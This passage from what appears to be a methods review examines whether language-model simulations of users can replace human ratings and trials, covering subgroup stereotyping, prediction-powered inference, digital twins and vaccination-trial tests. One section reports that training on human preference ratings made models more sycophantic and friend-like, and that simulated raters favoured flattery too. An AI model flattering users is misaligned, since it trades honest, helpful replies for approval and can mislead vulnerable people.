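The group test used five opinion surveys and did not include DICES. On questions where groups differed most, the models scored lower when predicting a specific group than when predicting the whole population. The average drop was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 1.5 for age, 5.0 for politics and 9.9 for how religious people were. Hu and colleagues also found that assistant training improved predictions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where opinion was most divided, which is where pluralistic preference data are needed most.

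It's unclear whether newer models would change these results. The newest models in these tests were from the GPT-5 generation. Larger models generally matched people better in both Occhipinti's and Hu's tests, so later models may well predict overall ratings more accurately. But in Occhipinti's tests, a model's size had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether a persona prompt helped. Park and colleagues' twins also kept exaggerating experimental effects when run on Claude Opus 5.5.

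### The same 100 raters, simulated

Two simple simulators show what these errors do to training. A flattening simulator gives every persona its group's most common answer. A stereotyping simulator has every religious persona accept the religious reply and every non-religious persona object to it.

| Source of ratings | Religious objectors, of 75 | Non-religious objectors, of 25 | All objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
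| Real people | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Flattening simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotyping simulator | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Both simulators would pass a test of individual accuracy, since the flattening one is right about 80 people and the stereotyping one about 77. The stereotyping simulator would also do well on the overall distribution, because it predicts 25 objectors instead of 20. It would score 83 on SimBench's basic formula, compared with 33 for the flattening simulator. Its stereotyping would show up only when its predictions are checked within each group.

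A single model trained on the flattening simulator's ratings would learn that nobody minds the religious reply. One trained on the stereotyping simulator's ratings would also write that reply almost every time. Its data would include the objections, but they would have no effect because the 75 simulated people who don't object still outnumber the 25 who do.

The stereotypes do more harm once the developer personalises the model. The model would then learn never to offer the religious reply to non-religious users, including the 14 in 25 who would have accepted it, and always to offer it to religious users, including the 9 who object. A personalised model trained on the flattening simulator would offer the reply to everybody.

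Real ratings don't guarantee a good result either. Among the non-religious raters, 14 accept the religious reply and 11 object to it. With β = 0.1, training would turn this nearly even split into odds of (14/11)¹⁰, or about 11 to 1, in favour of that reply. To respect the 11 objectors, the developer would need a distributional method or a model that asks users what they want.

In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, simulated users also matched people better in aggregate than individually. GPT-4o played each returning participant, using their demographics and their own statements about their values. Its combined rankings of the four models had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the human rankings, although a correlation across four models is weak evidence. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held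 the conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. In the conversations it held itself, it also ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time. A developer who didn't shuffle the order could mistake this effect for a preference.

### Liking a reply and being harmed by it

Even perfect simulated ratings would show what people like, which can differ from how a reply affects them. The group that objects most to a reply may be the one it harms least. For example, a non-religious user who objects to the religious reply may be annoyed for a minute, while a religious user with worsening depression may find it comforting, rate it highly and put off seeing a doctor.

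Kirk and colleagues found that people rate models higher for some of the traits that worry researchers. Training on PRISM ratings made models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants preferred the trained models. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy also made people less willing to repair a relationship.

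The simulated participants favoured sycophantic models about as much as real participants did, so a developer who trained a model on their ratings would reproduce the sycophancy. Adding more groups to the data wouldn't prevent this if members of every group enjoy flattery.

Safety ratings such as those in DICES come closer to measuring harm, because raters judge whether a reply is dangerous rather than whether it is pleasant. But they rate conversations they did not take part in, so their answers show only which replies a group considers harmful.

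### The case for synthetic ratings

Synthetic ratings can cover people whom researchers struggle to reach. The survey behind PLURAL includes 92 countries, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that no feasible effort to collect human ratings could match that coverage. In their own study, they couldn't find enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on the recruitment website Prolific to evaluate the models trained for those countries, so nobody from either country checked the result.

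Simulated raters are also cheaper. Zhang and colleagues paid human raters between $28 and $90 an hour, while a model can rate thousands more replies for very little money. Using simulated raters spares people from reading disturbing material. The comments in these studies include racial abuse and descriptions of sexual violence, and the people best placed to judge such a comment are often the ones it attacks.

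Models tend to be least accurate for the groups that are hardest to recruit. Using DICES, Amin and colleagues had 16 models estimate the safety ratings given by college-educated people, then by college-educated women, then by college-educated Black or Latino women. Every model's error grew at each step. But several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general, so error didn't always grow as groups became narrower. A developer can't tell whether it will grow for a particular group without asking some of that group's members.

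Synthetic ratings are most useful for choosing which replies people should rate. If a model predicts that a group will object to 50 of 5,000 replies, the developer can pay members of that group to read those 50, along with a random sample of the rest to catch what the model missed. This takes them much less time than reading all 5,000 and exposes them to less abuse, and the developer still trains the chatbot on their own answers.

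Better accuracy wouldn't remove one objection to using synthetic ratings as the final answer. Preference data work somewhat like a vote on how a chatbot should behave, and using simulated raters means voting on behalf of people without asking them. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing participants with simulations could deprive marginalised communities of the chance to shape decisions that affect them. Amin and colleagues, who make the strongest case for using models, accept that some decisions need the direct participation of those affected, even where a model's estimate is statistically better.

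People seem to prefer being asked for their preferences to having them inferred. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated ways of personalising an AI on usefulness, comfort and control. Methods based on stated preferences averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history averaged 52.5.

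## Testing and correcting simulated subgroup effects with human data

A developer who can run an experiment on some real people can use the results to correct a simulation's predictions. Comparing real and simulated reactions to the same output shows how wrong the simulation is, and the developer can then subtract that error from the predictions. The best-known way to do this is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023.

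### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a blunt reply lowers teenagers' wellbeing more than adults', compared with a gentle reply. The method has three steps:

1. Simulate thousands of teenagers and adults with each reply, and calculate the predicted effect on each group.
2. Run a randomised trial of the two replies on a calibration sample of real teenagers and adults, and simulate those same people as well. The simulated effect on them minus the real effect is the simulation's error.
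3. Subtract that error from the prediction of the large simulation.

If S is a simulated effect and H a human one, then

corrected effect = S(everyone) − [S(calibration sample) − H(calibration sample)]

The table applies this to invented numbers, in points of wellbeing.

| | Teenagers | Adults | Teenagers minus adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated effect, everyone | −3.0 | −5.0 | +2.0 |
| Simulated effect, calibration sample | −3.2 | −4.9 | +1.7 |
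| Human effect, calibration sample | −7.2 | −2.9 | −4.3 |
| Simulation's error | +4.0 | −2.0 | +6.0 |
| Corrected effect | −7.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |

The uncorrected simulation shows the blunt reply harming adults more, by 2 points. The corrected figures show it harming teenagers more, by 4.

Each group needs its own correction, as with the surrogate calibration described earlier. If the groups are the same size, the average error is +1, and subtracting it from both predictions would still leave adults ranked as the most harmed group, at −6 compared with −4 for teenagers. A pooled correction can also waste information when a developer wants only the overall average. In computer simulations with two equal groups in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), a pooled correction barely improved on human data alone when the predictions were more biased or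 noisier for one group, while correcting within each group did much better.

Rearranging the formula shows where the answer comes from:

corrected effect = H(calibration sample) + [S(everyone) − S(calibration sample)]

For the difference between teenagers and adults, this gives −4.3 + (2.0 − 1.7) = −4.0. The human data alone gave −4.3, and adding thousands of simulated people changed the estimate by 0.3. This adjustment accounts for chance differences between the calibration sample and the population, such as a few too many anxious teenagers in the sample.

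The calibration sample has to be a random draw from the population the developer is simulating, or the developer has to reweight it to resemble one. As Hullman and colleagues note, the developer also must not have trained the model on the sample's answers. Real people have to receive the reply, so PPI can't correct a prediction about a reply too dangerous to show anyone.

### How much weight the simulation deserves

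The adjustment in the second formula has noise of its own. If the simulated answers have nothing to do with the real ones, the adjustment adds only noise. Statisticians therefore multiply it by a weight, λ:

corrected effect = H(calibration sample) + λ × [S(everyone) − S(calibration sample)]

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated answers among people in the same arm of the trial. The table shows the variance of the corrected estimate relative to that of an estimate from the human data alone, assuming simulated answers are plentiful and vary as much as real ones.

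| Correlation ρ | Weight of 1: 2(1 − ρ) | Best weight: 1 − ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

With a weight of 1, the simulation makes the estimate less precise unless the correlation exceeds 0.5. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can avoid this without a new method, by adding the simulated answers to an ordinary regression alongside variables such as age or income. If the answers are uninformative, the regression will estimate a weight near zero for them.

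A simulation can predict an average effect well and still contribute nothing, because the correlation has to hold within an arm. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared people with their digital twins in 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. In one, a change of wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by a similar 0.94, but the correlation between people's answers and their own twins' answers within each arm was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect had the wrong sign. At the median correlation of 0.028, adding unlimited twins to a study of 1,000 people would help less than adding one more person. These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and old model, so the correlations could be higher now.

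### What a small group gains

The correction for a group depends on the humans sampled from that group. If a trial of 1,000 people includes 30 with a history of psychosis, and ρ is 0.3 for everyone, unlimited simulated users make each group's data about 10% more informative. That is equivalent to adding 96 participants to the group of 970 without such a history, but only three to the group of 30.

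The standard error of the effect on those 30 people falls from 7.3 points to 7.0. Even with a million more simulated users, the reply would have to change their wellbeing by about 20 points for the trial to detect it with 80% power.

Fifteen people per arm are also too few to estimate a good weight. A developer can fairly safely use the weight from the whole sample, because any fixed weight leaves the estimate right on average. Using the whole sample's correction is much riskier, because it assumes that the simulation's errors are the same for people with psychosis as for everyone else. Wang and colleagues tried applying a correction from one sample of Americans to another. They don't present the results as accurate for the second sample, because nobody had asked those people the questions. A developer who corrected simulated people in crisis with data from healthy volunteers would also lack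 answers from the people being simulated.

### What human data and simulations have gained together

Published gains from adding simulated data to human data are small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combination was at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two large surveys. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have enough human data to measure the simulation's error reliably would be just as happy with the human data alone.

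In the foreign-policy experiments of Zhu and colleagues, correcting GPT-4o's predictions with a quarter of the human data roughly halved their typical error, but the same human data did equally well without GPT-4o. The mean error was 0.086 with human data alone, 0.085 when GPT-4o's predictions were given the estimated weight, and 0.100 when they were given a weight of 1. The estimated weights were only about 0.11 to 0.12, so the simulation contributed little to the corrected results.

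Zhu and colleagues then drew human samples that overrepresented some kind of person, such as conservatives or the highly educated. A simulation could improve the estimates from these samples only if it captured how the effect differs between the people in the sample and the people missing from it, so this indirectly tests subgroup effects. Across 120,000 draws, GPT-4o's adjustment was in the right direction 53.9% of the time and reduced the error 40.7% of the time, while the average error rose.

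Zhu and colleagues suggest that the effects may have differed little between groups, which would have left nothing for the simulation to correct. They also gave the simulation a weight of 1 in this test, and a smaller weight would probably have done less damage. Neither point is a reason for a developer to replace missing groups with simulated users.

Arbour and colleagues compared language models with ordinary statistical methods in four experiments. In two of them, with 600 people each, they gave GPT-5.4 each participant's full Twin-2K-500 profile, about 127,000 characters long. They compared it with ridge regression, a standard method, using ten items from the same profile. The other two experiments come from business. The table shows how much each approach reduced the variance of the estimated effect.

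| Experiment | Language model | Ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| Default option for green energy | 14% | 14% |
| Default option for organ donation | 2% | 4% |
| Marketing email | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Search results on an online platform | 1.3% | 15.5% |

In the last experiment, the ordinary method adjusted for the same outcome measured before the experiment began. Chatbot trials can likewise measure wellbeing at the start and adjust for it, which costs far less than building a twin of each participant. Combining the two approaches usually helped slightly, and Arbour and colleagues recommend routinely adding AI predictions because doing so is cheap and does no harm.

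Less careful uses of the twins made the estimates worse. Giving the twins a weight of 1 raised the variance by 36% for organ donation and 8% for green energy. Using twins to fill in how each person would have answered in the other arm gave both estimated effects the wrong sign.

Human data can also be put in the prompt. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure a simulation by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. They used American polls conducted after the models' training, with results for 20 demographic and political groups. The strongest model predicted a group's results as accurately as a random sample of 27 group members would. When the prompt included the result for the whole population, the equivalent sample was 163 members.

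That is the most encouraging group-level result in this line of work, and it comes from current models. But it concerns what groups think rather than how an output changes them. Nobody has shown that giving a model the average effect of a chatbot's reply would help it as much in predicting who reacts worst. Bang and colleagues advise keeping human samples for underrepresented groups.

They also found that adding more models is a poor substitute for surveying people. For questions about the whole population, adding 12 other models to the strongest one was worth 1.5 extra respondents, while showing the strongest model the real results of three other questions from the poll was worth seven. In a larger set of surveys, when the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

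### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tried to use human data more ambitiously, by training the simulation on a pilot of the same trial it had to predict. It used two completed trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. In Ghana, villagers watched a placebo video, a health message, or an offer of about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated. In Sweden, 8,286 adults received either no treatment or one of five treatments, including a payment of about $24. Official records showed who got vaccinated, so these trials measured behaviour, which most tests of simulations do not.

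The researchers simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four open-weight models. They also trained those four on 87,680 records from related experiments and surveys, on a pilot containing a fifth of the trial, or on both in sequence. They compared the predictions with the three-fifths of the trial withheld from all the models.

Without the pilot, the simulations made large errors. The untrained models missed vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. The Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points, but the four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Those models had become very sensitive to the wording of a treatment. Wording explained 61% to 72% of the variation in three models' predictions, but 0.2% of the variation among people.

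Training on the pilot made the simulations look much better, with more than 80% of their vaccination rates in each trial falling within sampling error of the real ones. The simulated effects were less accurate. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, with ranges across models.

| Forecast of the treatment effects | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
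| Trained on related studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Trained on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| "No effect" every time, no model | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Sampling noise in the human results could by itself produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. An error below those levels is therefore no evidence that a model learned how the treatments change behaviour. (The lowest figures for Ghana in the first two rows belong to a model that may have read the published results.)

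The trained models had mostly copied the pilot data. In the Swedish pilot, vaccination happened to be only 1.6 points higher with the payment, and the models trained on it predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points instead of 4.7. In Ghana, where whole villages tended to make the same choice, the models learned the names of the pilot villages that had vaccinated, which didn't help them predict what other villages would do. The smaller cash offer raised vaccination by 22.4 points in the pilot and 13.3 points in the rest of the trial, but by only 1.8 to 6.6 points in the simulation of the rest.

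The same copying would be worse for subgroup differences, which are noisier than average effects in any pilot. If the eight anxious people who received a blunt reply in a pilot happened to have a bad week, a model trained on that pilot could predict that blunt replies harm anxious people. Simulating thousands of users would then reproduce this effect with very small standard errors. A developer has to test such a model on people who weren't in the pilot.

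Batistoni and colleagues also used the predictions in a version of PPI. In Sweden, this increased the effective size of the human sample by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to the original 1,657. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain in every arm. In Ghana, no gain was distinguishable from zero. Spreading the measured participants across all the villages there, instead of concentrating them in 45, would have helped far more, cutting the standard error by 31% to 41%.

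The correction worked best with the model's probability that a person would get vaccinated. When the researchers instead used a simulated "yes" or "no", which looks more like a real person's answer, the average gain from the models trained on the Swedish pilot fell from 10% to 2%.

### What a match can prove

A forecast of "no effect" did well in both trials because the effects were small and the measurements were noisy. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) turns this into a check researchers can make before running any simulation.

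Researchers often say that a simulation matches people if they can be confident that the two effects differ by less than some margin, δ. Let b be the human effect and SE its standard error. A fake simulation that always predicts zero passes this test whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

Passing the same test is then no evidence that a real simulation can respond to the treatment. The margin δ also has a lower limit. If δ is no larger than 1.645 × SE, no independent simulation can pass, however good it is. A match is informative only when δ lies between these limits.

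Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments described earlier, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 comparisons, but the fake simulation also passed on 42 of those 58. Only GPT-4 passed on the other 16. A simulation that ignored the treatment but had GPT-4's level of noise would be expected to produce only 1.58 such cases, so GPT-4 was responding to the treatments. However, the count of 58 is a poor measure of how well it did so.

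The check is demanding for subgroup differences. With 1,000 people and two groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13 standard deviations. If the measured difference is 0.05, no simulation can pass with a margin below about 0.21, and one that predicts zero passes with any margin above about 0.26, so only margins between these values are informative. If the measured difference were 0.40, the informative range would extend to about 0.61. A developer who wants to validate a simulation's subgroup differences therefore needs human experiments in which some groups clearly react differently.

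Shao and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. State what the simulation is for, which quantity it has to get right and how large an error is acceptable.
2. Calculate both limits from the human data.
3. Run the simulation, and report whether it passes where a prediction of zero fails.
4. Add checks suited to the claim, such as whether the simulated outcome has room to change.
5. Report every outcome, including the failures.

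The fourth step matters for people who start out badly off. A simulated depressed user who starts at 3 out of 100 on wellbeing can't lose 10 points. A similar limit appeared in a group discussion simulated with Claude Sonnet 5.5, where groups mentioned 27.24 of 30 facts on average without help. They could therefore gain at most 2.76 facts on average, less than the 2.9 that human groups gained from a facilitator.

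In another test, Shao and colleagues simulated two experiments that told people how many others support climate action. Sonnet 5.5 passed on three of the four comparisons involving people's intentions, while always predicting no effect would have passed on all four. Sonnet 5.5 also understated how much one message changed beliefs about other people's views, simulating a shift of 0.065 standard deviations when the shift in humans was 0.351.

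But Sonnet 5.5 did well at predicting who would change their beliefs most. People who had underestimated support more tended to revise their beliefs more, and the simulation reproduced this pattern at close to its human strength in both experiments. Each persona prompt included the person's prior belief, so the model could work out how much of the message was news to them. Simulations may be more trustworthy for differences like this, where a known trait directly determines what in an output is new to a person, than for differences between teenagers and adults.

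### A procedure for finding and testing groups

Simulations can still help a developer decide which groups to study. For example, a reply might harm five of 40 candidate groups more than average. If a simulation flags three of those five and ten of the other 35, the developer has 13 groups to investigate. Choosing 13 at random would find 1.6 of the five on average, so the simulation nearly doubles the number found. It also produces ten false leads and misses two of the five. The following procedure uses the leads and limits the damage from the misses.

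1. Simulate many kinds of users and list the groups with the worst predicted effects. Add groups suggested by clinicians and by people who have lived with the condition, and a few chosen at random from those the simulation shows as unharmed. Without the random ones, nobody will learn what the simulation misses.

2. Before collecting human data, write down the groups, the two outputs to compare, the outcome, the scale and the number of comparisons. As *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains, researchers who let the data choose the groups have to account for that choice in their uncertainty. A developer can search simulated data as freely as they like, provided that new people supply the test.

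3. Recruit extra people from the chosen groups, and measure the outcome before the trial as well as after it. Compare outputs that are ethical to show, such as the current chatbot and a safer version. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and predictions.

4. Calculate each subgroup difference from the humans alone, then with a weighted correction made separately within each group. Report both, along with the weight. If they disagree sharply, look for a mistake in the sampling before believing the simulation.

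5. Score the simulation against a forecast of "no difference".

A suitable score for the last step is the proportion by which the simulation reduces the squared error:

skill = 1 − Σ(simulated difference − human difference)² / Σ(human difference)²

A perfect simulation has a skill of 1, and one that is no better than always predicting zero has a skill of 0. If the human differences for three groups are −4, +1 and 0, and the simulated ones are −6, −3 and +4, the skill is 1 − 36/17, or about −1.1. The simulation correctly identifies the group harmed most, but its predictions are less accurate overall than predicting zero for all three groups. Halving the predictions raises the skill to about 0.34. Shao and colleagues saw a similar improvement for average effects, where rescaling GPT-4's exaggerated predictions raised the skill from 0.10 to 0.66. They chose the scaling factor for each study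 using only the other studies. A developer should also use separate data to choose the factor, because fitting it to the groups being tested will make the simulation look more accurate than it is.

The published results should put each group in one of four categories: a difference found, a large difference ruled out, too few people to tell, or not tested. Developers will be tempted to merge the last three into "no difference found". For a chatbot used by the public, the untested groups will probably include young children and people in the middle of a psychotic episode. The report should name these groups and explain why they weren't tested. It can also include the simulation's predictions for them, labeled as uncorrected by human data.
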